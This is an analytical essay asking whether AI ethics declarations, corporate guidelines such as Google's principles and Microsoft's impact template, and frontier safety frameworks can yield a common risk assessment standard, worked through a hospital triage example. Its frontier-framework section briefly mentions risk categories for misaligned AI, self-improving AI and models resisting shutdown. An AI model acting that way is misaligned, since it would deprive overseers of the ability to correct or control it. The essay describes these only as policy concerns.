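# AI ethics initiatives, corporate guidelines and public inquiries: can they support a common risk assessment standard?

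## What is a common risk assessment standard, and why was AI said to lack one?

A risk assessment standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a shared method for working out what harm an AI system may do to people and society, and deciding whether that harm is too great. Since about 2016, citizens' groups, professional bodies, companies and governments have published hundreds of non-binding documents on how developers should build AI and how others should judge it. But a hospital or bank that wants to check a particular system has no agreed way of using these documents to decide whether the harm it may do is too great.

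In *AI and Big Data*, an article for the journal *Computer Law & Security Review*, the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero (2018) wrote that citizens, companies, software developers and computer scientists increasingly wanted organisations to use data in ethically and socially responsible ways, but that no legislation set out how to do this. As evidence of this demand among citizens, he pointed to Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to the US Congress about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and to the news organisation ProPublica's reporting on biased algorithms. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation required organisations to assess risky uses of personal data in advance, and its drafters had mentioned discrimination and social disadvantage among the risks. But he thought the assessment templates that national data protection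 authorities were then issuing did not sufficiently address ethical and social questions.

Bottom-up initiatives, corporate guidelines and public investigations emerged in the absence of a common risk assessment standard for AI. Mantelero thought they only partly made up for the lack of one, and he attributed their main limitation to the "variety of values, approaches and models adopted". He proposed a uniform model centred on human rights, the Human Rights, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment (HRESIA).

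The evidence he cited is uneven. He cited a single study for the bottom-up initiatives, in which Ester Fritsch, Irina Shklovski and Rachel Douglas-Jones analysed manifestos about the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection). He listed more examples for corporate guidance, including DeepMind's new ethics research unit, the ethics board of Axon (a maker of police equipment), the guidelines Google was drafting after its employees protested against a defence project, a Facebook team working on bias, and a Microsoft research group on fairness and accountability. He also included the Asilomar AI Principles, which fit poorly in this category because a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, launched them and many of the signatories were scientists.

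For public investigations he named Cédric Villani's report on a French AI strategy and a report by a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament. The others in that group had yet to produce results: a project at the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights to map the effects of big data, studies at the Council of Europe, and the European Commission's call for an expert group on AI. Much of the variety in the spring of 2018 was therefore between kinds of initiative, such as an ethics board, a manifesto and a call for experts. These didn't give conflicting answers to the same question, because only some of them gave answers.

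Mantelero's footnote for the claim about variety itself points to one phrase in *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018), a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a panel that advises the European Commission. In March 2018, the Group called the efforts then under way "a patchwork of disparate initiatives". It listed them over about two pages, including a policy paper from the engineers' association IEEE, ethics codes at IBM, Microsoft and DeepMind, the Asilomar principles, a draft declaration from Montreal and the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, but did not compare their contents.

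The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies had slightly different concerns from Mantelero's. It feared "ethics shopping", in which developers move their work to regions with lower ethical standards, and that a few regions, disciplines or industries would dominate the debate. It wanted a broad public process leading to an internationally recognised ethical and legal framework, and proposed nine principles as a start, from human dignity to sustainability. Such a framework would address disagreement about values, but would not by itself tell anyone how to score a system. Neither Mantelero nor the group had measured how far the documents disagreed, so the diagnosis is best read as a plausible hypothesis from informed observers.

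### Risk, harm and impact assessment

Some vocabulary is necessary before anyone can test it. The EU's AI Act, the Union's main law on the subject, gives a standard definition of risk: the probability that harm occurs, combined with the severity of that harm. The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists 68 definitions from the Act, and harm itself is not among them. The nearest thing is a list of the outcomes that make an incident "serious":

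- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The legislators required damage to health or property to be serious before it counts, but set no such condition for a breach of fundamental-rights law. That difference reflects a judgement about values, even though the definition looks technical.

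Severity is how bad a harm would be, and likelihood is how probable it is. In the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a guide to assessing AI systems for their effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, severity has three components. Scale is how serious the harm is. Scope includes how many people it reaches, how vulnerable they are and how long it lasts. Reversibility is how far anyone can undo it. An assessor then has to combine severity with likelihood, and the EU definition leaves the method open. Many assessors score each and multiply the two scores, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can get the same result. People disagree about whether that is sensible.

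The same guide is soft law, meaning rules and recommendations that guide conduct but that courts cannot enforce. The Council of Europe offers it to governments and companies, which may adopt all or part of it, or ignore it.

It is also an example of an impact assessment, a structured examination of what a system may do to people and society, which an organisation usually carries out before using the system. This one has four elements. The assessors first study the system and its setting to find out what makes harm more likely and whether AI suits the problem. They also consult the people the system may affect, assess the risks and impacts in detail, and draw up a plan to reduce them, which they revisit as the system or its setting changes.

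### The six parts of an assessment

Mantelero reduced many existing assessment models to a set of benchmark values and someone who applies them to a case. That is a fair summary of where the hard choices lie, but a rating requires more. Suppose an emergency department is considering buying an AI tool that uses patients' symptoms and records to rank them by urgency. To rate the tool's risk, the hospital has to settle six things.

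1. Scope, or what the assessment covers. The hospital might examine only the software, or also the nurses who rely on it and the patients who wait longer because of it. Say it includes all of these.
2. The benchmark, the set of values or rights against which the assessors judge the tool. Here it is patient safety, equal treatment and privacy.
3. The scoring scale. The assessors give each harm 1 to 5 for severity and 1 to 5 for likelihood, and multiply. A heart attack that the tool ranks too low scores 5 × 1 = 5. Longer waits for patients who speak the local language badly score 3 × 4 = 12. A leak of medical records scores 4 × 1 = 4.
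4. The aggregation rule, which turns the three scores into one rating. If the hospital takes the worst score, the tool rates 12. If it takes the average, the tool rates 7.
5. The assessor. This could be the vendor, the hospital's own staff, an outside auditor or a committee with patients on it, and they may not agree that the waits deserve a 3.
6. The threshold, the level at which the hospital must act. If it is 10, the tool fails under the worst-score rule, and the hospital has to fix the language problem before using it. Under the averaging rule the same tool passes.

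The numbers are invented, but the dependence on the aggregation rule is real, and the first three steps don't determine which rule is right.

Sometimes the benchmark constrains the other parts. Mantelero distinguished assessments that weigh risks against benefits from assessments that start from rights. In the first kind, an assessor could weigh faster care for most patients against slower care for a few. For the second kind, Mantelero quoted the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which holds that nobody should offset a harm to one human right with a good deed elsewhere, the way a company offsets carbon emissions. An assessor who accepts this can't use an aggregation rule that subtracts benefits from harms, so two hospitals with different benchmarks may also use different aggregation rules.

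The designer of an assessment also has to decide whether the values used as its benchmark are universal or local, and whether they come from law or from ethics and social custom. Mantelero did not treat these options as mutually exclusive, and his own model combines them.

### Three things a common standard may mean

The term "common standard" is ambiguous. People who call for one may want a common benchmark, so that every assessor judges systems against the same values. They may want a common procedure, so that every assessor follows the same steps. Or they may want comparable results, so that a rating of 12 means the same thing whichever assessor gives it.

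Differences in approach can rule out one kind of common standard but still allow another. Two hospitals that disagree about how much privacy matters can still both define the scope, consult patients, score the harms and publish their reasons. They then have a common procedure without a common benchmark, and a regulator could at least check that neither had skipped a step. Conversely, two assessors may agree that a tool must not discriminate but measure discrimination differently, or choose different aggregation rules, and produce ratings that can't be usefully compared.

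Comparable results are the most demanding of the three. They require the same scope and benchmark, the same scale and aggregation rule, and assessors who would give roughly the same scores to the same facts. They do not require the same threshold. A cautious hospital and a less cautious one could agree that a tool's risk score is 12 but disagree about whether to buy it. Some apparent disagreements about risk are probably differences in threshold like this one, which do not make the results less comparable.

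The 2018 proposals called for different kinds of common standard. The European Group on Ethics asked above all for shared values, which are a common benchmark. The Council of Europe has since produced something closer to a common procedure, though users may reorder its elements or leave some out. Mantelero's position is less clear. He wrote that his model "offers a common standard", and a page earlier that it "is not a standard but a self-assessment tool". The two remarks are consistent if the first refers to the benchmark and general procedure, which every user would share, and the second to consequences, since organisations would remain free to decide whether and how to act on what they found. He did not promise that two users would reach the same rating.

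### Why values were the expected obstacle

In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection*, an October report for the Council of Europe, Mantelero (2018) argued that AI is harder to standardise than data security because social and ethical values depend on context and differ between communities. The values behind data security come from the technology, so an assessor can apply them in different settings. For example, a hospital in Oslo and a bank in Lisbon both want data integrity, which means that nobody has altered or corrupted the records, for much the same reasons. With social and ethical values, it is harder to say what an assessor should measure a system against.

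The contrast seems mostly right, though it is one of degree. Even in security, the severity of a leak depends on the community. A medical record that shows an HIV infection can ruin someone's life in one place and cause mild embarrassment in another. Engineers anywhere can still use the same methods to determine whether the records leaked, but not whether it is acceptable for software to decide who sees a doctor first.

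Mantelero (2022) returned to this sort of case in *Beyond Data*. Even after developers have dealt with every effect of a system on people's legal rights, a community may still have to decide whether it wants AI to choose which patients enter intensive care or which students enter university. He saw these as questions about what sort of society people want. Philosophical tradition doesn't settle them. Someone who judges acts by their consequences might rank patients by the years of life treatment would save, while someone who starts from duties might refuse to rank people in that way at all. A developer could pick either approach and call the result ethical. Mantelero also repeated his 2018 diagnosis almost word for word, and added that the debate on AI regulation had not yet produced a clear assessment model.

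This argument involves two kinds of variety, and the first, variety between sectors, is not a serious obstacle. Mantelero himself thought that healthcare and smart cities (towns that run services on sensor data) need separate assessments, because freedom of choice and the avoidance of harm may matter most in healthcare, while civic participation and equal treatment may matter most in smart cities. If everyone who assesses a hospital tool uses the healthcare values, the results can still be comparable among hospital tools, and few people need to compare the risk of a triage system with that of a traffic camera.

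Variety between communities is more serious, because two assessors of the same triage tool, in two countries or two parts of one city, may legitimately use different benchmarks. The Council of Europe's 2017 guidelines on big data, which Mantelero had helped to draft, address this by arranging values in three layers. The most general layer comes from international human rights charters and is the only one that is the same for everybody. The second contains the particular community's values, and the third contains more specific values that an ethics committee selects for the particular use of data. How much of a rating the shared layer can determine depends on how much communities differ in their other values. On that question, Mantelero cited a World Economic Forum paper but did not compare any particular communities himself.

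## What do bottom-up ethics initiatives give an assessor?

A bottom-up initiative is a non-binding ethics document that researchers, professionals, civil society groups or citizens write of their own accord. If communities differ in their values, these documents are a good place to look for the differences. They also show how much of an assessment people write down without being asked.

### Who wrote them, and for whom

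Mantelero's evidence on bottom-up initiatives came from Fritsch, Shklovski and Douglas-Jones, who studied 28 documents published by European designers and developers between 2010 and 2017 in *Calling for a Revolution* (2018). Nearly all the documents were about the Internet of Things. The researchers coded them by hand in three rounds, looking first for recurring terms and concerns, then for words that the writers shared without agreeing on their meaning, and finally for themes that the writers raised without naming.

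The initiatives shared the word "open" but did not all use it in the same way. For The Things Network, which builds networks for connected devices, openness meant spreading control of the network among as many people as possible. For Arduino, a maker of open-source electronics, it was also a way for users to share their work and build better products. Authors disagreed about remedies too. The design studio TOPP rejected giving users control of their data and called for transparency instead, while Arduino held that users should always control who gets access. Most authors wanted designers to be responsible, but Fritsch and colleagues found "little agreement" on what responsibility meant, who should take it on or what it was for.

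This is decent but limited evidence of variety. The researchers picked texts partly for their forceful calls for change, so moderate documents were less likely to be included. Disagreement was also sharper about who should do what than about what was valuable. At least half of the documents expressed concern about sustainability, and 13 contained objections to technology that is everywhere but invisible.

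The Asilomar AI Principles came out of an expert meeting in California in January 2017. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), its staff drew up a list from earlier reports and surveyed the attendees. Small groups reworked the text at the meeting, and the staff kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported. The first principle is that research should aim to create beneficial intelligence, and much of the list is for researchers, developers and funders.

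A coalition of campaigners drafted *The Toronto Declaration* (2018), which is about equality and discrimination in machine learning. Five policy specialists at Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now wrote the first version, and a steering committee of seven helped to shape it. According to the declaration's *Authors* page, 32 people then discussed and edited it at a one-day meeting in Toronto the day before publication. The declaration puts equality first and sets out separate duties for states and companies.

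The Université de Montréal used citizen deliberation to develop the *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Dilhac, Abrassart and colleagues, 2018). A committee of nine, mostly academics, wrote a preliminary text around seven values. More than 500 citizens, experts and representatives of interested groups then discussed it in 15 workshops, some lasting three hours in public libraries and others a whole day. They worked through scenarios about ethical problems AI might cause in hospitals, courts, cities and workplaces. The final text has ten principles, from well-being to sustainable development, and is intended for politicians and anyone who wants to take part in responsible AI development.

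Several hundred AI researchers and engineers contributed to the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which IEEE, a professional body, published at the end of 2017. This version has five general principles (human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency and awareness of misuse), and its main readers are the people who design systems.

The most recent of the six, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), is a signature campaign that two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched during the United Nations General Assembly. In a few paragraphs, its signatories call on governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its primary value is preventing severe and irreversible harm, such as engineered pandemics or a loss of human control over AI.

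### What they supply and what they leave open

The initiatives supply the six parts of an assessment unevenly.

| Initiative | Scope | Benchmark | Scoring scale | Aggregation rule | Assessor | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet of Things manifestos | Connected devices, sometimes over their whole lifetime | Openness, transparency, privacy, sustainability | One author proposed classes of device by their impact on living things | None reported | Mostly the designers | None reported |
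| Asilomar principles | AI research and advanced AI | 23 principles | None | None | Open | None |
| Toronto Declaration | Machine learning systems, from before purchase to daily use | Equality and non-discrimination in human rights law | None | No scores to combine, but states may not use discriminatory tools at all | States and companies, with outside audits for significant risks | In words |
| Montréal Declaration | AI systems, including the environmental cost of hardware | Ten principles without a hierarchy | None | Weights vary with circumstances | Developers, with tests open to authorities and stakeholders | In words, for a few cases |
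| *Ethically Aligned Design* | Design of autonomous and intelligent systems | Five general principles | No common one | No common one | Mainly designers | No common one |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Advanced AI, both its uses and its behaviour | Prevention of "universally unacceptable" risks | None | None, though a prohibition allows no offsetting benefits | Perhaps an international verification body | Left to governments |

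These initiatives generally state values and leave the calculations to others. Every row of the table has a benchmark, but none has a scale that a hospital could use to score a triage tool. Some drafters did write fragments of aggregation rules and thresholds, but these conflict.

The hospital tool sped up care for most patients but lengthened waits for those who speak the local language poorly. One clause of the Montréal Declaration forbids AI that makes people worse off unless it brings about greater well-being than they could otherwise attain. A hospital could cite this clause to defend the longer waits, since most patients gain. The clause on discrimination counts against them, but the Declaration lets users give some principles more weight than others "depending on the circumstances", so the hospital decides which clause matters more.

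A public hospital that followed the Toronto Declaration would have much less freedom. The Declaration uses the definition of discrimination in international law, which covers discrimination based on language, and requires states to "refrain altogether" from using tools that lead to discriminatory outcomes, even if other patients benefit. The test for a private hospital is looser. It should not use the system if the risk of discrimination is "too high or impossible to mitigate". Only the second half of this threshold helps an assessor, because the Declaration does not define "too high".

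The Montréal team left out scores on principle. Its members wrote in the declaration's preamble that "numbers cannot determine what has moral value", and in their report they rejected resolving dilemmas with a fixed ranking of values. This is a reasonable objection to letting a formula decide, but a weaker one to using scores to record what assessors think so that others can dispute it. The workshop participants did have priorities, and considered responsibility the most pressing principle, followed by autonomy and privacy. The declaration lists responsibility ninth and does not rank its principles, so an assessor who wants to know how citizens would weight the values will learn more from the report on the workshops.

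Even when nearly everyone supports a principle, they may disagree about how likely a risk is. One of the Asilomar principles is that, without consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The Future of Life Institute published comments from two computer scientists who had signed it. Roman Yampolskiy took it as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that. Dan Weld agreed with the wording but disliked the suggestion that superhuman AI was close, and was much more worried about job losses. If asked to score the likelihood of catastrophe from 1 to 5, the two would probably have given different numbers.

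The drafters of these documents weren't trying to write assessment models, so these limits don't make the documents failures. The Toronto Declaration refers readers to existing methods, including the impact assessments under European data protection law. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gave examples of possible prohibitions, such as a ban on AI that replicates itself without human authorisation, but endorsed none of them and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Their account of events up to mid-2026 lists six workshops in five countries, but no agreement between governments. They report that the same six areas of risk came up independently in every workshop. That is encouraging, but the campaign convened the workshops itself, and agreeing on areas of risk is still far from agreeing on a threshold in any of them.

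### From *Ethically Aligned Design* to IEEE 7000

Of the six organisations, only IEEE went on to write a detailed procedure. While some of its members were drafting *Ethically Aligned Design*, others began work on a standard for engineers, IEEE 7000. Sarah Spiekermann, an information systems scholar who took part, reports in *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2021) that the work took five years and hundreds of online discussions. The working group answered more than a thousand comments over three ballots, and IEEE approved the seventh draft in June 2021. The international standards body ISO published the text as its own standard in November 2022.

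*From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann, 2021) names the change of approach in its title. A list of values such as privacy, security, transparency and fairness is the same for every project, whereas IEEE 7000 requires each project team to find out which values matter for its own system and then build them in. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) presents this approach as a combination of innovation management, risk management and software engineering.

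Suppose the vendor of the triage tool follows the standard. The details of the example are invented, but the four steps come from IEEE 7000.

1. The team describes how the tool will operate and in what setting. Nurses enter symptoms, the tool ranks the patients, and the ranking affects people who never see the screen.
2. The team asks stakeholders which values the tool may promote or damage. They consider its good and bad consequences, its effects on people's character and the duties it might lead someone to breach. The team then puts the values in order of priority. Say that patient safety comes first and equal treatment second.
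3. The team turns each important value into ethical value requirements, which are conditions that have to hold if the value is to be real in practice. For equal treatment, one condition might be that patients who need an interpreter wait no longer than others who are equally ill.
4. The engineers work out what could prevent this, how serious the problem would be and which features would control it. If the tool tends to misread translated answers, they might require a nurse to check every low ranking based on them. A programmer can build that check and a tester can find out whether it works.

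Alongside these steps, the team has to manage transparency, which largely means keeping records. Anyone with access to the records can trace the nurse's check back to equal treatment, or see why the team gave some other value a low priority. If the waits turn out to be unequal anyway, or the tool affects a value nobody had thought of, the team can return to the requirements and revise the design.

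This offers far more than the declarations do, and it avoids the disagreement about values by letting every project set its own priorities. It also means that IEEE 7000 supplies a common procedure without a common benchmark. According to IEEE's summary of its *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design*, organisations communicate about values with "selected stakeholders", and organisations of any size can fit the processes into their own way of developing systems. Each organisation therefore chooses whom to ask, which values take priority, how serious each problem is and how much risk may remain. Two vendors could follow the standard faithfully, and one could require the nurse's check while the other decides that it slows down care too much.

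Spiekermann and Winkler report that organisations have tried the method in various case studies. Such studies can show that a team can carry out the steps. To test whether the results are comparable, several teams could apply the standard to the same system independently.

### Whom do the initiatives represent?

A common complaint is that a small and privileged group writes these documents. Gwendolyn Blue and Mél Hogan, two academics in Canada, make this complaint about the Asilomar principles. They note that many of the signatories are wealthy and powerful, and they place the principles in a tradition, begun in biotechnology, of using expert consensus to contain public controversy.

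The complaint is mostly right about numbers. An encyclopedia article, *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, puts attendance at just over a hundred, and says 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed later. Those later signatories could only accept or reject the text, so they added to its support but had no influence on its wording. In Toronto, only about four of the 32 people at the drafting meeting represented organisations or programmes focused on Africa, Asia or Latin America. For IEEE 7000, Spiekermann counts 154 experts who took part at some point, 34 members of the working group and 77 voters, of whom 93% approved the text. She calls the participants "self-selected".

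The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is deliberately selective. It invites signatures from people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", and counts more than 300 prominent figures and over 90 organisations among its signatories. An article on the AI policy site of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, suggests some wider support for the idea. It mentions a public consultation in which thousands of citizens and experts prioritised enforceable red lines, though they did not write the call.

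The initiatives also share participants. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio took part at Asilomar, helped to write the Montréal text and signed the call for red lines. The director of IEEE's ethics initiative attended the drafting meeting in Toronto. Shared values in these documents are therefore weaker evidence of agreement than they would be if the drafters had worked independently.

The Montréal Declaration is the best counterexample, and it suggests that wider participation changes the content. After the workshops, the drafters split justice into equity and inclusion, and added principles on caution and the environment. They kept the final say, and the 18 people credited with the writing are nearly all researchers in Quebec. Still, an assessor who used the final text as a benchmark would have to consider the electricity a system consumes, which one using the preliminary text might have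 ignored.

Citizens and designers also seem to disagree about who should act. Every round table in Montréal gave priority to legal provisions, whereas Fritsch and colleagues found no manifesto that explicitly called for political or judicial change. The comparison is rough because the technologies and questions differed, but it would not be surprising if designers looked for solutions in design.

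How much this matters depends on what the assessor takes from a document. The case for the Toronto Declaration's benchmark rests mainly on human rights law, which governments had accepted long before 32 people met to edit the text, so the size of the meeting is not a strong objection to it. Who takes part matters more for severity scores, because people who have waited for hours in an emergency department without an interpreter know things about the harm that an engineer may not. The Declaration suggests giving affected groups decision-making power in the design, testing and review of public systems. Under IEEE 7000, the organisation selects the stakeholders, so a vendor that invited only fluent speakers might score the severity of those waits as 1 instead of 3.

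## What do companies' AI guidelines commit them to?

The vendor of the triage tool may also have its own rules. Corporate guidelines are of three kinds. Published principles state what a company values. Internal procedures tell employees how to check a product before release. Frontier safety frameworks, which developers of the most capable models have published since 2023, describe how a company will assess and limit severe risks such as biological weapons. Procedures and frameworks cover much more of a risk assessment than principles do, but a company can rewrite all three. Since the start of 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each rewritten, or begun to rewrite, an important guideline.

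### Google's principles before and after 2025

In June 2018, Google published the guidelines it had been drafting when Mantelero wrote his article. They set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, and four kinds of AI that Google would not pursue. These were technologies "that cause or are likely to cause overall harm", as quoted by Data Center Dynamics, weapons and anything else whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates international norms, and technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

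The entry on overall harm allowed Google to go ahead despite a material risk if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risk. The entry on weapons had no such exception.

In February 2025, Google replaced the principles and dropped the list. In the new text, quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025), Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep AI in line with users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights. It also commits to building AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

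James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defended the change in a blog post. They wrote that the principles dated from 2018 and needed updating, and described a "global competition" for leadership in AI (Fortune, 2025). They argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with the same values should work together. But the post did not mention the promises Google had removed. US Senator Ed Markey complained about this in a letter to the company and called the new language vague (Senator Markey's office).

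The 2018 text ruled out building weapons regardless of the benefit, but under the 2025 text Google weighs their benefits and risks as it does for other products. Google therefore kept most of its benchmark but changed the aggregation rule and removed a threshold. The argument about democracies is a serious reason to work with an allied army, though it would also have supported a narrower exception for national defence. It's a weaker reason for dropping the promise on surveillance. Google could reply that its commitment to human rights covers surveillance anyway, but an employee objecting to a project would find the old promise easier to use.

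### Microsoft's impact assessment template

Even principles that stay the same may have little effect on daily work. Linnet Taylor and Lina Dencik interviewed people in technology firms and observed industry events between 2014 and 2019. Their paper *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (2020) describes a dilemma. If a company tells its employees to be fair, they will have different ideas of fairness, but if it gives them a precise list of harms, they may feel free to do anything that isn't on the list.

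The second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, published in June 2022, divides six principles into 17 goals with requirements for product teams. The first goal requires a team to complete an impact assessment early in development and update it at least once a year, whenever the team adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release. Microsoft also published the assessment template, which has five sections and combines open questions with a few fixed ones.

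1. **System information.** The team records the tool's name, the authors and reviewers of the assessment, and the stage of development. It explains in plain language what it is building and why, and lists the features, the links to other systems, the countries and languages, the way customers will run the tool, and each intended use. The language field might already reveal that nobody has planned for patients who need an interpreter.
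2. **Intended uses.** For each use, the team explains why the tool suits the purpose, and lists the people it may affect with the possible benefits and harms for each group. It names who will oversee the tool and who will make decisions from its output. It then considers whether the tool might work less well for some groups, distribute resources unequally, or stereotype people. The longer waits belong here. Finally, the team describes how mature the technology is, how complex the task and the setting are, and what role people play.
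3. **Adverse impact.** The team identifies uses that company policy restricts and uses that the tool does not support. It writes down known limitations, and what failure or misuse would do to each group. Then it answers three questions. Could the tool affect someone's legal position or life opportunities? Could it injure anyone physically or psychologically? Could it threaten human rights? A yes to any of them makes this a "sensitive use", which the team has to report to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. A tool that may rank a heart attack too low clearly qualifies.
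4. **Data requirements.** The team describes the data it needs and checks whether its existing datasets are suitable. Records from a hospital where everyone speaks the local language would not be.
5. **Summary of impact.** The team collects the harms from the earlier sections, proposes a first mitigation for each, and marks which of the 17 goals apply. The reviewers then sign.

This is a real procedure, and two teams at Microsoft would probably both refer the triage tool to the same office. But the template has no scale for severity or likelihood and no aggregation rule. Its three questions determine whether a system needs further review, and the reviewers still have to decide what level of risk would stop a release. Outsiders seldom see a completed form, so a hospital can't compare Microsoft's judgement with another vendor's.

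A form about one product also leaves out the business around it. Taylor and Dencik cite Cambridge Analytica and its partner Global Science Research, where employees of both companies claimed to have followed research ethics and the law in their own part of the work.

### How frontier safety frameworks set thresholds

Unlike the hospital, which scored the harms from a particular use of a tool, a frontier developer usually starts with a capability threshold. This is an ability that would make a model dangerous without additional safeguards. The developer then tests whether the model has that ability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy based on such thresholds in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies.

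The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, sets out that framework's categories. The account of who decides at Google DeepMind comes from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms.

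| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment |
| Thresholds | Four described capabilities, two of them for weapons | "High" if a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones | Critical Capability Levels and, since April 2026, Tracked Capability Levels in some domains |
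| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in some cases also the board and a separate trust | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
| What happens when a model crosses a threshold | Planned safeguards apply, and the company explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk | At High, sufficient safeguards before deployment; at Critical, during development too | Mitigations and a recommended security level, with an approved safety case before broad deployment |

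The companies' categories overlap most on weapons. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, and only Google DeepMind has one for manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the threshold's definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings.

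The companies also set different thresholds for severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and its threshold for novel weapons refers to events at least comparable to COVID-19. An attack that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition but might not meet Anthropic's. Longer waits in one emergency department are far below both thresholds, so these frameworks would not help the hospital.

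A capability threshold can sound exact and still be hard to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress in AI runs at twice its previous rate, plausibly because AI has automated much of the work. Doubling the rate means two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, the year's improvement is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9, so a developer would have to observe or expect something like an 81-fold improvement in one year.

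In July 2026, Anthropic added that it would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other factors were slowing it down by as much. The company says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady overall rate does not indicate. AI could therefore be doing a very large share of the research without crossing this part of the threshold. Anthropic admits that it has found the idea difficult to turn into a test. In February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, it wrote that such assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

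Companies' risk assessments are arguments more than scores. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. In the section on misaligned AI, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes claims with likelihoods in words. It rates severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely", and rates the company as "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from such misalignment if it exists. A reader can dispute each claim separately, which is useful. But "very unlikely" may mean one chance in twenty to one company and one in a thousand to another.

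### When a model reaches the threshold

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may be less safe.

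Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. If it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If all the competitors with such models can make similarly strong arguments, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies if one close competitor is careless, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, must approve any decision that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

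The reasoning about competitors is plausible, but it makes release decisions hard to compare. Anthropic could assess two identical models a year apart, then delay the first but release the second because a rival had caught up. However, it also promises to report the absolute level of risk, which an outside assessor could compare.

OpenAI has had to apply its highest threshold, Critical. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced stronger monitoring and security, and the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools, Astra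 could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The threshold seems to have changed what OpenAI did, at some expense. But the company was also rewriting the framework as the model approached the threshold. The new version may well be stricter, and experience with a dangerous model is a good reason to revise rules written without it. Still, the revision would be more reassuring if someone outside the company had to approve it. Accounts even differ on who does the assessing inside the company. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported the team's disbandment in July, but that OpenAI says the team remains.

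Companies can also delay training when no threshold requires it. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the company's actions as voluntary first steps towards legislation he would like to see.

### Ethics boards at Axon and Google

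Outside advisers are an obvious safeguard when a company writes the rules and judges its own compliance, and Mantelero's model includes an expert committee. Axon, the police equipment maker, set up an ethics board in 2018 with specialists in AI, policing and civil liberties. The board worked fairly well for a while. In 2019 it advised against face recognition on police body cameras and published its reasons, and Axon agreed not to sell the technology.

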